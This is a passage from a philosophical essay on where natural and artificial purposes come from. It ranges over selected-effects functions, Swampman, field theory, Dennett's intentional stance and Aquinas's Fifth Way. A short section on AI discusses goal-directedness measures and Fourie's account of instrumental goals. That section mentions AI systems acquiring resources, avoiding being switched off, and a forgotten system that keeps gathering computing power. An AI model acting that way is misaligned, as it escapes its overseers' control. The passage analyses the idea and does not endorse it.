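Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they make a noise, and they pump blood as a result of being there. As with Hegel's elm, the explanation for their presence has to refer to what earlier hearts did.

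Wright meant the formula to cover watches as well as hearts, and it is loose enough to include Van Gulick's stick. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied functions more closely to selection. On their *selected-effects* theory, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier traits of that type. For example, animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, and the offspring inherited instructions for building similar hearts. Pumping is therefore a heart's function, even if that particular heart fails to pump.

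This theory explains malfunction well. As Millikan points out in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, a device can have a function that it is unable to perform. Failure can even be the usual outcome. Nearly all sperm fail to fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still what sperm are for, because the few that succeeded are the reason the rest exist.

The theory also solves a problem that organisational accounts had with the bacterium whose receptor only ever meets D-fucose, the sugar it can't use. If earlier receptors spread because they led bacteria to galactose, then this one is for finding galactose, even if the cell can no longer digest it. This standard applies because the receptor is a copy of those earlier ones. The theory stops the regress too, since natural selection has no purposes that need explaining.

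Philosophers disagree about how much selection explains. The philosopher Elliott Sober compared it to a teacher who admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any particular child can. Sober thought that selection likewise explains why most hearts pump well, but not why any particular heart does. Neander replied that selection is cumulative. A complex organ needs many changes, and when selection spreads one of them, the next can occur in more individuals that already have it. This makes such an organ much more likely to arise at all. Neander seems to be right about complex organs, though Sober's point may still hold for a trait that arises in one step.

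Selection also doesn't explain behaviour in the way a person's wish for tea explains why she puts the kettle on. In *Functions*, Bigelow and Pargetter say that people who reject functions commonly assume a function would have to exist now and have effects now. A selected effect doesn't meet this condition. Your heart beats because of its muscles and electrical signals, and what your ancestors' hearts did explains only why you have an organ of this kind. That is enough for the explanatory link we asked for, because we allowed the link to be to a system's existence instead of its behaviour.

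### A standard or only a cause

Suppose a family would have died out if its ancestors hadn't become rich through piracy. A great-great-granddaughter who becomes a dentist isn't failing at anything, even though she exists because her ancestors were good pirates. So something that exists because of what its ancestors did doesn't, for that reason alone, have a standard to meet.

A selected-effects theorist can reply that piracy wasn't an inherited trait that spread by outcompeting its rivals. But the theorist then needs to explain why copying and competition should create a standard when ordinary descent does not. Bedau's example of crystals that undergo selection in a lifeless world raises the same doubt.

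The theorist's best answer is that "malfunction" just means failing to do what explains why things of this type are there. On this view, a heart's history gives us a principled way to choose one standard over others. The cardiologist's standard, not the teacher's, is right for the heart because the murmurs that leaking hearts made don't explain why anyone has a heart today. I think this is an advantage over comparing the heart with whatever standard we like, but it doesn't make a bad heart bad *for* anyone.

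It can also be difficult to decide which part of a trait's history determines its function. The embryos of blind Mexican cavefish begin to grow eyes, which then degenerate. Their ancestors in rivers had eyes because eyes helped them see, whereas their more recent ancestors in caves did at least as well without them. Godfrey-Smith later proposed that functions depend on recent selection, which implies that a blind cavefish isn't defective. That seems sensible, but the theory then needs a reason to count recent selection and ignore ancient selection. One reason could be that recent selection explains why a trait is still there, while ancient selection explains only how it first became common.

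Even when selection clearly gives something a function, the function may not belong to the organism. Some house mice carry a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype, which impairs sperm that lack it. A male with one copy can therefore pass it to nearly all his offspring instead of half, but males with two copies are sterile if they survive. Selection favoured the haplotype because it impairs rival sperm, so on this theory that is its function, but it is hardly one of the mouse's purposes. To get from the functions of parts to the purposes of a whole animal, we need to know which parts work for the animal, and we can't always learn that from selection.

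### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp, destroying him and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into an exact replica of him. This "Swampman" goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise the friends, since he has never met them, and doesn't mean anything by the sounds he makes.

In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (2014) is more interested in Swampman's lack of ancestors than in the lack of a personal past that interested Davidson. Nothing in his body is there because of what similar parts did before, so she concludes that his organs work properly or improperly only relative to an observer's interests. By this reasoning, making soup is as much his brain's function as thinking is, if the brain would make a good soup for cannibals.

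Millikan argues that this dispute is about more than the word "function". Her argument concerns what makes things members of the same kind. Scientists can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one frog, because frogs have common causes for their resemblance. They inherit copies of earlier frogs' genes, selection removes many harmful mutations, and the genes in a population have to work together. Swampman, by contrast, resembles Davidson because their molecules have the same arrangement. Davidson therefore belongs to one kind with other people and to another with Swampman, but no kind includes both Swampman and other people.

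Millikan argues that we can use human biology to predict that Swampman's mouth will water at the sight of food only by comparing him with Davidson. We infer that Davidson has the reflex because he is human, and that Swampman has it because he is like Davidson. She also doubts that we could define a kind by physical resemblance to human beings in general, because we could turn a swamp person into an elephant or the Eiffel Tower one molecule at a time without crossing any obvious boundary.

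This is a good argument against judging Swampman as a defective or healthy *human being*, but it doesn't rule out some other standard. If a blood clot stopped his heart an hour after the lightning, we could predict his death from how his organs depend on each other, without comparing him with Davidson or anyone else. His body keeps itself going, which the Eiffel Tower doesn't do, so the lack of a sharp boundary between them doesn't show that there is no important difference.

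*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* proposes, as a compromise, that what matters for the contents of thoughts is whether the structures on which thoughts depend have the right kind of cause for their *continued* presence. If we apply the same idea to hearts, Swampman's heart could acquire a function soon after the lightning, since it would still be there partly because it had been pumping blood. But that function would come from how Swampman maintains himself, not from natural selection.

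Bigelow and Pargetter say that a trait has a function, whatever its history, if it gives the organism a propensity to survive in its natural habitat. Swampman's heart would have a function immediately, provided we could say what his natural habitat is. But a heart too weak to pump gives its owner no such propensity, so to say that it still has a function, the theory has to refer to what hearts of that type normally do. It isn't obvious which type a heart with no history belongs to.

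A selected-effects theorist can accept that Swampman has no functions and say that we shouldn't design a theory of biology around something that will never happen. But there must have been a first generation of living cells. On the selected-effects theory, their parts, like those of Nguyen's Eve, had no functions, but identical parts doing the same jobs some generations later had them. This is consistent, though it makes a cell's functions depend on something other than what keeps the cell alive.

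Whether selection can give a system a purpose of its *own* depends on what we include in the system's nature. If a bacterium's nature is only its present organisation, then a standard from its ancestors comes from outside it, as a two-pound coin's value does. But Millikan follows biologists who define species by descent. If being *E. coli* partly consists in descending from other *E. coli*, then a standard that comes from that descent is part of what the bacterium is, and it involves no user or observer. In this wider sense, selection could give a system a purpose of its own, but only if the system has the right ancestry and we can identify which functions belong to the whole organism.

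### Surrounding fields

Babcock and McShea argue that guidance always comes from outside, from what they call a field. A field is any physical structure that surrounds a smaller thing and can direct it, such as a sugar gradient in a pond or the magnetic field that sea turtles use to find a beach. Babcock and McShea think philosophers have been wrong to look for guidance inside natural things ever since Aristotle attributed an inner source of change to them.

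Young sunflowers, for example, turn during the day to follow the sun. The parts that detect light and bend the stem are inside the plant, but nothing inside it carries the information about which way to turn. In a greenhouse where the light stays in one place, sunflowers stop moving from east to west. If an animal knocks a plant sideways outdoors, the sunlight still guides it back on course. The field of sunlight therefore explains why the plant's movement is plastic and persistent.

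*Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) treats "external" as relative to a level. In a fruit fly embryo, chemical gradients guide cells as they develop into different parts of the body. The gradients are outside each cell but inside the embryo. This is a useful correction to the debate because the same source of purpose could be transcendent for a cell and immanent for the animal that contains it.

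But a field doesn't seem to determine the goal of the thing it directs. Seedlings of some tropical vines in the genus *Monstera* grow towards darkness, which usually leads them to a tree trunk they can climb. Light guides sunflowers in the opposite direction, so the difference must be in the plants. Babcock and McShea discuss an organism that starts avoiding light when one of its genes changes state. They reply that the moving organism and the gene are two separate goal-directed systems, and that some other field probably controls the gene. This may explain what changes the gene, but the same light leads the organism somewhere else after the change. So something in the organism makes one direction the goal, and the light provides the information it needs to head that way.

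A field doesn't give a system a standard for what counts as a mistake, either. In another of Babcock and McShea's examples, a moth circles a light bulb, and the light is its field. The light directs the moth around the bulb as reliably as it would if circling were good for the moth, even though the bulb may burn it. The same is true of a bacterium in a gradient of D-fucose. To explain why either organism is making a mistake, we would have to mention its welfare, upkeep or evolutionary past.

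McShea and Babcock compare two watches. On their view, an old mechanical watch is not goal-directed, because nothing brings it back to the right time when it runs slow. A modern watch that gets its time from a phone is goal-directed, because the signal corrects it. But the mechanical watch still has a standard, which it fails to meet when it runs slow, even though no field directs it. And if someone sets the phone to the wrong time zone, the field that directs the modern watch will move it away from its standard, because the phone's signal will keep it on the wrong time.

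*Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (Babcock and McShea 2023) treats the possibility of failure as essential to having a goal. Squirrels eat most acorns, and lions miss more gazelles than they catch. But an outcome can fail to occur without anything having gone wrong. McShea and Babcock accept that a marble in a bowl is goal-directed, because gravity guides it, but only to a very small degree, because it lacks a beetle's nested layers of guidance. Tugby raised this option, and it still gives the marble a goal without a standard by which missing that goal would count as going wrong.

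This is not a failure of the theory on its own terms, because Babcock and McShea say that they are explaining goal-directed behaviour, not function, and that they aren't trying to define teleology. The theory also avoids a regress of borrowed purposes. Fields lie inside larger fields, up to the surroundings in which a species evolves, but a field can guide what is inside it without having purposes. Babcock and McShea apply the same scheme to people, and suggest that a desire is a larger and slower brain state that surrounds and guides conscious thoughts, though they admit that there is no positive evidence for this yet.

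Field theory therefore replaces the idea of a system's own purpose with an account of what guides the system and at which level. That account may be more useful to a biologist who wants to know how turtles find their beach, but it doesn't explain what would make one place the right one for a turtle to reach.

### The intentional stance

Dennett's better-known contribution to the subject is the *intentional stance*. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We can use physics, as we do for a falling stone. We can assume it will work as its designers intended, as we do with an alarm clock. Or we can treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. This last method, the intentional stance, is often the only practical way to predict a chess computer's moves. Nobody can calculate what all the circuits will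 do, but we can ask what move a good player who wanted to win would make.

For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to be reliably predictable in this way. We then judge the system's behaviour by what a rational agent with those desires would do, and this standard applies because treating the system as such an agent works. However, if a computer keeps making losing moves, we can say either that it is trying to win and playing badly or that it is trying to lose and playing well. We may have to choose whichever description predicts its behaviour better overall. So if a defect changes all of a system's behaviour, we may predict it best by assigning it a different goal, as happened with the miscalibrated thermostat.

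If a system has goals only because an actual observer takes the stance toward it, the regress returns, because observers have goals too, including the goal of predicting well. Dennett instead thought that the patterns we find when we take the stance are really there, even if nobody notices them. On his view, Martians who could predict all our movements from physics would miss something if they didn't see that we were, say, buying and selling shares. But if the patterns are there without observers, they seem to be patterns in what systems do and would do. That would make Dennett's theory a kind of dispositional account, with the same difficulty in explaining how a whole system could malfunction.

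Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, emphasise the observer's role much more and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise a measure that Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024, largely with AI systems in mind. On this measure, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is trying to achieve that goal as fully as possible. A mouse that wanders at random through a maze gets the lowest score for seeking cheese, and one that always takes the single best route gets the highest.

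Rajcic and Søgaard first consider a case with no cheese. No route is then better than any other, so the measure gives a score of zero both to a mouse that searches everywhere and to one that wanders aimlessly. Zero may be right for the aimless mouse, but the searching mouse is like Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole, which could have a goal even though it had no chance of achieving it.

The mouse's goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. It might be to eat the cheese now or just to get it before another mouse does. Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder because each mouse's best choice now depends on the other's. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods for dealing with this exist, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible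 decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to identify each network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance, which they take as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, since different sets of weights can achieve the same thing.

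The experiment seems too weak to support that conclusion. A network's weights determine how it sorts every example, so they contain the relevant information even if this program couldn't extract it. We could probably find out which task a network had learned by testing it on examples from both tasks. I also doubt that a network has the *goal* of sorting examples just because someone trained it to do so.

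Rajcic and Søgaard's arguments about cheese are stronger, but not all of them show that goals depend on the observer. We can distinguish some of the mouse's possible goals by offering it a different food, or cheese that it can't eat until tomorrow. They themselves observe that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it doesn't exist. A result can also be relative to a model without being a matter of opinion. Once we specify a goal and describe the maze, how well that goal predicts the mouse's choices is a matter of fact. But we lack a fact that makes one specification the right one, and we would need such a fact to say that the goal was the mouse's own.

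If Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a measurement shows only how well a model fits a system, it is a mistake to ask whether the mouse has a goal of its own. They suggest studying how goal-directed behaviour arises when agents interact in realistic simulations, without assuming that each agent has a goal inside it. This could be a good way to find out whether an AI system is dangerous, but it gives up the idea that a system has a purpose of its own rather than explaining it.

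### Ends imposed on machines

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, treats the ends of AI systems as real but imposed. For Aristotle, a wooden bed can burn because it is made of wood, but nothing in the wood is directed at sleep. People give the bed that end when they make it and maintain it by using the bed. Fourie thinks AI systems are artefacts in the same sense. Silicon conducts electricity by its own nature, while ends such as serving users or getting a high score come from design, training and use.

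Fourie uses this to explain *instrumental goals*, the goals a system pursues as means to something else. Researchers worry that a system might acquire resources or avoid being switched off as such a means, even though nobody asked it to. Fourie appeals to what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, as when a house requires bricks and beams if it is to exist. Similarly, if people train a system to make long-term plans and then use it where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources to achieve the end they gave it. Other unwanted behaviour may be accidental, like meeting someone who owes you money when you went to the market for vegetables. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as normal features of complex artefacts and not expect to eliminate them like software bugs.

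Hypothetical necessity can't explain this behaviour alone. A house needs bricks, but that need doesn't make an unfinished house acquire them. We also need to know what in the system makes it do what its end requires, and the obvious answer is that training strengthened dispositions that led to high scores. The conclusion about management is also weaker than it sounds, because Fourie suggests making systems plan over shorter periods, which would remove the need for some instrumental goals.

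Calling an end "imposed" also leaves open whether people only caused the system to have it or whether their wishes ground it as well. Suppose a company trains a system to carry out a task and then closes, and the system keeps acquiring computing power for the task on a server everyone has forgotten. If its end lapsed when people stopped wanting the task done, hypothetical necessity no longer explains why it acquires computing power, because the system no longer has an end that requires it. If the end remains, something other than anyone's present wishes must sustain it. This could be what its makers once intended, as with the hammer in the attic, or the system's present dispositions, or the history of training that preserved those dispositions because of what they achieved. Either of the last two could give the system an end that its makers never had in mind.

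## Purposes from a divine or independent good

If a system's purpose comes from its maker, we still have to ask where the maker's own ends come from. Natural selection has no ends, so it is hard to see how it could set a standard. Plato and Aquinas looked for a source that could supply a standard without getting it from something else. Such a source would end the regress, but it would still have to supply the right standard for a particular system and help explain what that system does.

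Theories of this kind differ on the source of purposes. William Paley attributed them to a mind that makes things for a purpose, as a watchmaker does. Aquinas attributed them to a mind that gives things natures and directs them through those natures. The source could also be a good that has no mind, and Plato's dialogues contain both a craftsman and a good of this sort.

### Plato's craftsman and the Form of the Good

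In the *Phaedo*, Socrates remembers hearing that Anaxagoras had made Mind the cause of everything. This delighted him, because a mind would arrange each thing in the best way, so explaining a thing would only require finding out what was best for it. But Anaxagoras went on to explain things by air and water. Socrates compares this to saying that he is sitting in prison because of his bones and sinews, without mentioning that he thought it right to stay.

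In the *Timaeus*, the missing mind is a craftsman, the Demiurge, who makes disorderly moving material into a living world by copying an eternal model. He does so because he is good, and someone good is never jealous. Ruse (2023), in *Darwin and Design*, identifies the craftsman with the Form of the Good, which in the *Republic* gives everything we can know its being. But Ruse also says that the craftsman modelled the world on this Form, which is inconsistent with identifying the two, since a craftsman is distinct from the model he copies.

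If the craftsman and the Form are separate, the craftsman resembles a builder working from someone else's drawings. The house exists because of the builder, but the drawings determine whether a wall is in the wrong place. The regress of standards then ends with the Form rather than the craftsman's mind. Augustine avoided this separation by identifying the Form with God.

In *Natural Theology* (1802), Paley explains purposes in nature by a craftsman, without appealing to a Form. He argues that if we found a watch on a heath, we would conclude from how its parts work together that somebody made it to tell the time, and that we should draw the same kind of conclusion about an eye. On this account, an eye is for seeing in the way a watch is for telling the time.

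### The Fifth Way

Aquinas gives five arguments for the existence of God in the *Summa Theologiae* (I.2.3). The last, known as the Fifth Way, goes roughly like this:

1. Some natural things that lack intelligence act for an end. We can see this because they always or usually act in the same way, so as to obtain what is best.
2. So they reach their ends by tendency and not by chance.
3. Nothing that lacks intelligence tends towards an end unless something with knowledge and intelligence directs it, as an archer directs an arrow.
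4. So there is an intelligent being who directs all natural things to their ends, and we call this being God.

Aquinas doesn't say which things he has in mind in premise 1. He could mean only plants and animals, and elsewhere he mentions swallows building nests and plants sending down roots for nourishment. But the conclusion covers all natural things, so Weigel (2024), in *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way*, favours a reading that includes stones and fire. Aquinas certainly believed that every agent acts for an end. He reasoned that if a thing were not set on a particular effect, it would not do one thing rather than another. Weigel gives the example of oaks, which produce acorns and never apples.

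Weigel explains that Aquinas didn't use "best" to mean perfect, but to mean that God gave each thing the best disposition "not absolutely so, but according to its proper end". Human beings aren't the fastest animals, but their legs are good enough for the life they lead. Aquinas also thought that existing is good in itself, so anything that keeps itself in existence obtains some good. But in this sense a granite boulder obtains some good just by lasting, so premise 1 doesn't help us distinguish it from a bacterium.

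Regular behaviour is not enough to support Premise 2, because the tides are regular too. Aquinas's best argument is about heat, which by its nature breaks things down. This helps a living body only up to a certain point and in a certain way, and nothing about heat explains why it stops there. A physiologist can now explain how sweating cools the body, but we may still want to know why the body has such a useful mechanism.

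The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which the Fifth Way states without defending. Owens (2020), in *Aquinas' Fifth Way*, suggests that Aquinas was trying to make his readers notice something so fundamental that they usually overlook it. Aquinas does give reasons in other works. One is that only an intellect can know how things must relate to each other if they are to serve a common end. Another, on Weigel's reading, is that the end must somehow exist beforehand in a mind. Kant made a similar assumption about living things, and Hegel's answer about the elm and its ancestors works here too. William Ockham, writing in the century after Aquinas, accepted the connection between ends and minds but concluded that only voluntary actions have final causes.

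The step to a single being in line 4 also needs further support. Even if every arrow has an archer, it doesn't follow that one archer shoots them all. Aquinas argues elsewhere that things with different natures can't form one order unless a single governor brings them together. This doesn't seem true in general, because English is highly ordered and no single speaker arranged it.

### The acorn and the hammock

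The arrow is a misleading example in one respect, because nothing about an arrow makes a particular target its end. The archer could as easily have aimed at something else. If natural things were like that, no purpose would be their own. Weigel points out that Aquinas didn't think they were, since he held that a thing's inclination to an end follows from its form, meaning the kind of thing it is.

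Edward Feser develops this idea in "Between Aristotle and William Paley" (2013). He compares a living liana vine with a hammock that Tarzan makes out of lianas. The vine's parts have an inherent tendency to work together to take in water and grow, but no tendency to work together as a hammock. Feser (2014) distinguishes three positions. Paley thinks natural things get their ends entirely from a designer, as the hammock does. Aristotle, as people usually interpret him, thinks an acorn is directed towards becoming an oak by its own nature, and that no further source is needed. Aquinas agrees that the acorn's nature is the immediate source of its end, but thinks God is the source of that nature and so the ultimate source of the end.

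In *Four approaches to teleology*, Feser (2009) compares this to a medieval view about universals, such as roundness. Aristotle thought that roundness exists only in round things and in the minds of people who think about them. Augustine and Aquinas agreed that it exists in things and minds, but added that it existed beforehand as an idea in God's mind.

Feser also argues that without ends, nature would have no real causes. He thinks that if A regularly produces B, rather than C or nothing, A must be directed towards B. Someone who denies this is left with *occasionalism*, the view that God alone brings about effects in nature. On that view, as Freddoso explains in *God's General Concurrence with Secondary Causes*, yesterday's rain contributed nothing to the growth of the pine tree in your garden. Aquinas rejected occasionalism, but he held that nothing could act even for a moment unless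 God gave it the power to do so.

Philosophers such as George Molnar, C. B. Martin and U. T. Place held that dispositions are intrinsically directed at their manifestations. Hannegan (2018), in *Dispositional Essentialism, Directedness, and Inclination to an End*, recommends that such philosophers treat this directedness as a Thomist inclination. He thinks this would help them explain how dispositions produce their manifestations and why dispositions make a causal difference. He adds that such an inclination involves neither a mind in the thing nor backward causation. He may be right about powers, but his view makes premise 3 harder to defend, because if an inclination needs no mind in the thing that has it, we need a separate reason to think it needs one elsewhere.

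It is also doubtful that these inclinations supply a standard. In a comment on Feser's post, James Barham asked whether ordinary water or heavy water is the defective form of water. Another commenter replied that they are different substances, and that for lifeless things, having an end is basically just tending to produce certain effects. That answer is reasonable, but it means that water, like Koons's electron, has an end that it cannot do badly at.

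### One end with two sources

Feser compares natural ends to a reflection in a mirror. We can see the reflection without realising that it depends on the object in front of the glass, and an atheist can similarly recognise an acorn's end without realising that it depends on God. Feser uses the comparison only to make this point about knowledge. It would count against him if extended to whether the end belongs to the acorn, because the face in a mirror isn't the mirror's face. A lamp would suit him better, because the lamp itself lights the room even though it depends on a power station. An end could similarly belong to the acorn even though it comes from God.

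Which comparison is right depends on why premise 3 is supposed to be true. Suppose it is true because natures need a creator. Then God gives the acorn its nature, and that nature makes growing into an oak the acorn's end. The end is the acorn's own, like a coin's roundness. But then the acorn's nature is enough to explain what having the end consists in, and a defender of an immanent account could give the same explanation without mentioning God.

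Suppose premise 3 is true because an end can exist beforehand only in a mind. Then God's idea of the oak seems to be what gives the acorn an end at all, and the acorn's end looks more like the value of a two-pound coin. *A Plea to Thomists* (2024) mentions a related "inconsistency objection" from Schmid, who argued that Aquinas can't combine ends from God with ends that belong to natural things. Simon Kopf answers that God is the primary cause of the order in nature, and that created things are real secondary causes with ends of their own. This is a good answer to a question about causes, but it doesn't explain what it is for the acorn to have its end.

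A Thomist could reply that grounds can come in a series. The acorn has its end in virtue of its nature, and it has its nature in virtue of something in God, so the nearer ground is still in the acorn. This reply is consistent and fits the claim in *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas* that God directs natures through principles intrinsic to them. But the Thomist then has to say what about the acorn's nature makes an oak its goal, which is the same question that defenders of dispositions, welfare and self-maintenance tried to answer.

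Kant and Hegel's objection to imposed ends is strongest against Paley. If God shaped an elm as a watchmaker shapes a watch, the elm would just be a very complicated artefact. Kodaj sets aside ends that consist wholly in God's arrangement of mechanisms. In a world with such ends, Kodaj says, a naturalist would object to God rather than to the ends, since the ends are nothing over and above God's will.

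Hegel goes further. In a passage that Kreines summarises, he argues that even God would need means within the world to achieve a purpose there, and that a God wholly distinct from the world could only observe it. He concludes that any divine purposes must work through beings that act on purposes of their own, such as people. However, Aquinas's God creates things from nothing and doesn't need tools. A believer can therefore reject Hegel's premise that God needs means, though it is hard to say how anything could act without them.

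### Primroses and the Fifth Way

Darwin's theory bears on premise 3 more directly. *A Plea to Thomists* uses his work on the cowslip, *Primula veris*. Some cowslips have a long pistil and short stamens, while others have the reverse. Darwin showed that this difference makes crosses between the two forms more common, and that such crosses are more fertile and produce more vigorous offspring. So the species has two forms *because* they promote crossing. According to the philosopher James Lennox, this is a genuine explanation in terms of an end, and it doesn't involve anybody's intelligence.

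The article puts the disagreement in symbols. If *t* stands for teleology in living things and *g* for a God who is responsible for it, Aquinas's position is

t ∧ ¬(t → g) ⊢ ⊥

which means that we get a contradiction if we suppose that there is such teleology but that it doesn't imply God. Darwin showed how there could be such teleology without God's direction, so no contradiction follows. The article adds a complaint from Spinoza, who imagined people insisting that a stone fell from a roof in order to kill the man below. They keep asking what caused each circumstance until their opponent takes refuge in the will of God, which Spinoza called "the sanctuary of ignorance".

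Feser thinks Darwin's theory seriously threatens Paley's argument but doesn't threaten the Fifth Way at all. He seems right if premise 1 covers everything that regularly produces an effect, because natural selection doesn't explain why electrons repel each other. But the more things premise 1 covers, the less their ends resemble purposes. If we restrict the premise to living things, whose organs can malfunction, their ends are much more like purposes, but Darwin offers a rival explanation of them.

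Other Thomists don't think Feser's distinction protects the argument. Marie George sets out the Fifth Way as two syllogisms in *Thomistic Rebuttal of Some Common Objections to Paley's Argument from Design*, and holds that whether the ends are inherent makes no difference to the inference. In an earlier reply to Feser (2010), she accused him of neglecting the role of the good. Koons makes a related complaint in *The Fifth Way*. He thinks the argument depends on two facts: natural things have ends, and the world's substances work together so well that most of them usually achieve their ends. Feser, he says, ignores the second fact. If Koons is right, the argument depends on the kind of fit between living things and their surroundings that Darwin set out to explain.

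A Thomist could answer that selection explains only why cowslips have two forms, and doesn't turn crossing into an end that a cowslip can fail to achieve. As we have seen, this is a fair doubt about selection. But it also calls into question whether cowslips have ends in the full sense, and premise 1 was supposed to be obvious from observation.

### Plantinga's damaged eyes

Alvin Plantinga starts from standards of proper working rather than from regular behaviour. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), he argues that a true belief is knowledge only if the believer's faculties are working properly, according to a design plan that aims at truth. He then argues that nobody has explained, without appealing to a designer, what it is for something to work properly. If naturalists can't explain this, anyone who believes that hearts and minds can go wrong has a reason to believe in God.

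One of his examples concerns the theory that functions come from selection. A dictator's scientists introduce a mutation into a population he hates. People with the mutation see little more than a green blur, and using their eyes causes constant pain. The dictator has people without the mutation killed before they can have children, so after some generations almost everyone has such eyes. Selection has favoured these eyes because of how they work, so the theory seems to imply that they are working properly when they hurt and barely see.

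A naturalist can avoid this result by adding Bedau's condition that a function must involve something good for the organism. A defender of the organisational account can reply that the damaged eyes do nothing to maintain the body and that their owners survive only because the dictator spares them.

Plantinga's example also creates a problem for his own view. The damaged eyes do exactly what the scientists designed them to do. If eyes work properly when they work according to a design plan, Plantinga needs a reason why God's plan counts and the dictator's doesn't. The reason can't just be that God's plan came first, because when an engineer converts a petrol car to run on electricity, we judge the car by the new plan. The obvious answer is that God's plan is good for the people who have the eyes, but then the standard depends on what is good for them, and a naturalist can appeal to that too.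 Naturalists still have to explain what being good for someone consists in.

### God's own purposes

Critics often ask who designed the designer. Koons replies that this is no objection to the Fifth Way, because Aquinas has already argued for an uncaused cause of finite things and only needs to show that it is intelligent. Koons also argues in *Fifth Way* that the first cause couldn't be mindless, because something else could have directed a mindless cause to create the things it does. A mindless cause would therefore be the kind of thing that can have a cause, which the first cause is not. An intelligent cause can choose to create things simply because they are good.

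This would stop a regress of causes. To stop the regress of purposes, God must also have purposes that don't come from anything else, and it is doubtful that he does by the standards we applied to the bacterium. We said that a system with a purpose must be able to fail at it, but Aquinas's God is all-powerful. According to Aquinas, God also doesn't act to obtain something he lacks, but creates to share a goodness he already has.

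God's purposes don't explain his choices in the usual way either. A woman fills the kettle because she wants tea, and her wish comes before the act. Aquinas thought that God has no parts, so his willing an end and his willing the means to it are a single act. God wills one thing to exist for the sake of another, but willing the end doesn't cause him to will the means. For instance, God could will rain for the sake of crops without first wanting crops and then deciding on rain. If willing the end explained willing the means, the act would explain itself. So God's purposes explain how things in the world are related to each other, but not why God acts.

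We could exempt God from these demands only for a reason that doesn't apply equally to a bacterium. Having no cause isn't enough, since where a purpose came from doesn't determine whose it is. Having a mind might be, but human beings have minds too, so the regress could have stopped with us, and Aquinas would need some other reason to continue to God.

The most distinctive reason is that God doesn't have to meet a standard of goodness because he *is* goodness. Aquinas held this view, and William Alston later defended a version of it by comparing God to the metal bar that once defined the metre. Other things were a metre long if they matched the bar, but nobody could discover that the bar itself was too short. If God is the standard of goodness in this way, he can't fall short of it, and he answers to no further standard. A bacterium can make mistakes, such as swimming the wrong way, so it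 isn't a standard of this kind.

### The Euthyphro dilemma

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can ask the same question about purposes. Is finding sugar a bacterium's purpose because God directs it toward sugar, or does God direct it toward sugar because sugar is good for it?

If sugar is a bacterium's end only because God directs the bacterium to it, then God could have directed it to poison instead, and a bacterium that swam into the poison and burst would have succeeded. God would have set the standard of success as a householder sets a thermostat, and the standard would have nothing to do with the bacterium's welfare. But if God directs the bacterium to sugar because sugar is good for it, then sugar was already good for it, and that fact can explain the bacterium's purpose whether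 or not God exists.

A theist who identifies God with goodness can reject both options. On this view, things are good because they resemble God, and what he wills follows from his nature, so he neither chooses what is good nor consults a standard outside himself. Weigel quotes Aquinas's claim that material bodies "naturally desire to be". Aquinas thought creatures imitate God's goodness partly through this desire, so a bacterium would imitate God by feeding and repairing itself.

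But we can ask a similar question about God's nature. Is kindness good because God is kind, or is God good partly because he is kind? If kindness is good only because God has it, then cruelty would have been good if God had been cruel. Theists usually reply that God couldn't have been cruel. That may be true, but if they explain it by saying that cruelty is bad, they are relying on a standard that doesn't depend on God. Alston's comparison with the metre bar doesn't help here, because people could have chosen a shorter bar, and a metre would then have been shorter. Alston accepted that explanation has to end somewhere, and thought it could end with God as reasonably as with a general principle about goodness.

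Even if Alston is right about that, God's goodness doesn't determine which end belongs to which creature. A malaria parasite and the child it infects both keep themselves in existence. Aquinas thought that God permits some things to harm others for the good of the whole, since a lion couldn't live if no animals were killed. But if every creature resembles God by existing, we have to look at what the parasite is like to find out what counts as success *for the parasite*. The resemblance could explain why its success is good, but the parasite's nature has to explain why that success consists in multiplying.

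### A good without a mind

If goodness can be the final explanation, perhaps it doesn't need to be a person. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie argued in *Value and Existence* (1979) that the world may exist just because it is good that it should. He thought that even if nothing had existed, it would still have been true that a good world ought to exist, and that this requirement might be enough to produce one. He didn't think logic could prove this, but offered it as a possible explanation of why there is something rather than nothing.

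J. L. Mackie found it very strange that the need for a thing could bring it into existence without anyone being aware of the need and acting on it. This doesn't happen in ordinary life, where a hungry child may go on needing food. Leslie could say that his principle applies to reality as a whole and not to each item in it. At least the view isn't circular, because whether a world would be good doesn't depend on its already existing. It also avoids the regress, since a good that has no purposes can't have derived them from something else.

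It is much harder to see how such a good could give a particular bacterium a purpose. If the world exists because it is good as a whole, then every pebble in it exists for the same reason as every bacterium, so that reason can't explain why bacteria can malfunction and pebbles can't. It also doesn't follow that a bacterium should do what is good for itself, since the world might be better if it starved. Plato's craftsman solves this problem by looking at a model and making each thing accordingly, which the Form of the Good can't do because it isn't a mind.

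In passages that Feser quotes from *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), Thomas Nagel considers whether laws of nature, rather than a craftsman, might lead matter to organise itself towards life, consciousness and reason, with no one intending it. He isn't confident that the idea makes sense, though he can't see why it doesn't. John Haldane replies that a process can't produce anything greater than the power of its cause. If the process leads to rational beings, he argues, there must have been reason in the cause, which brings Nagel's view close to belief in a God outside the world. Feser points out that reason in the cause could instead be part of nature, as the Stoics believed.

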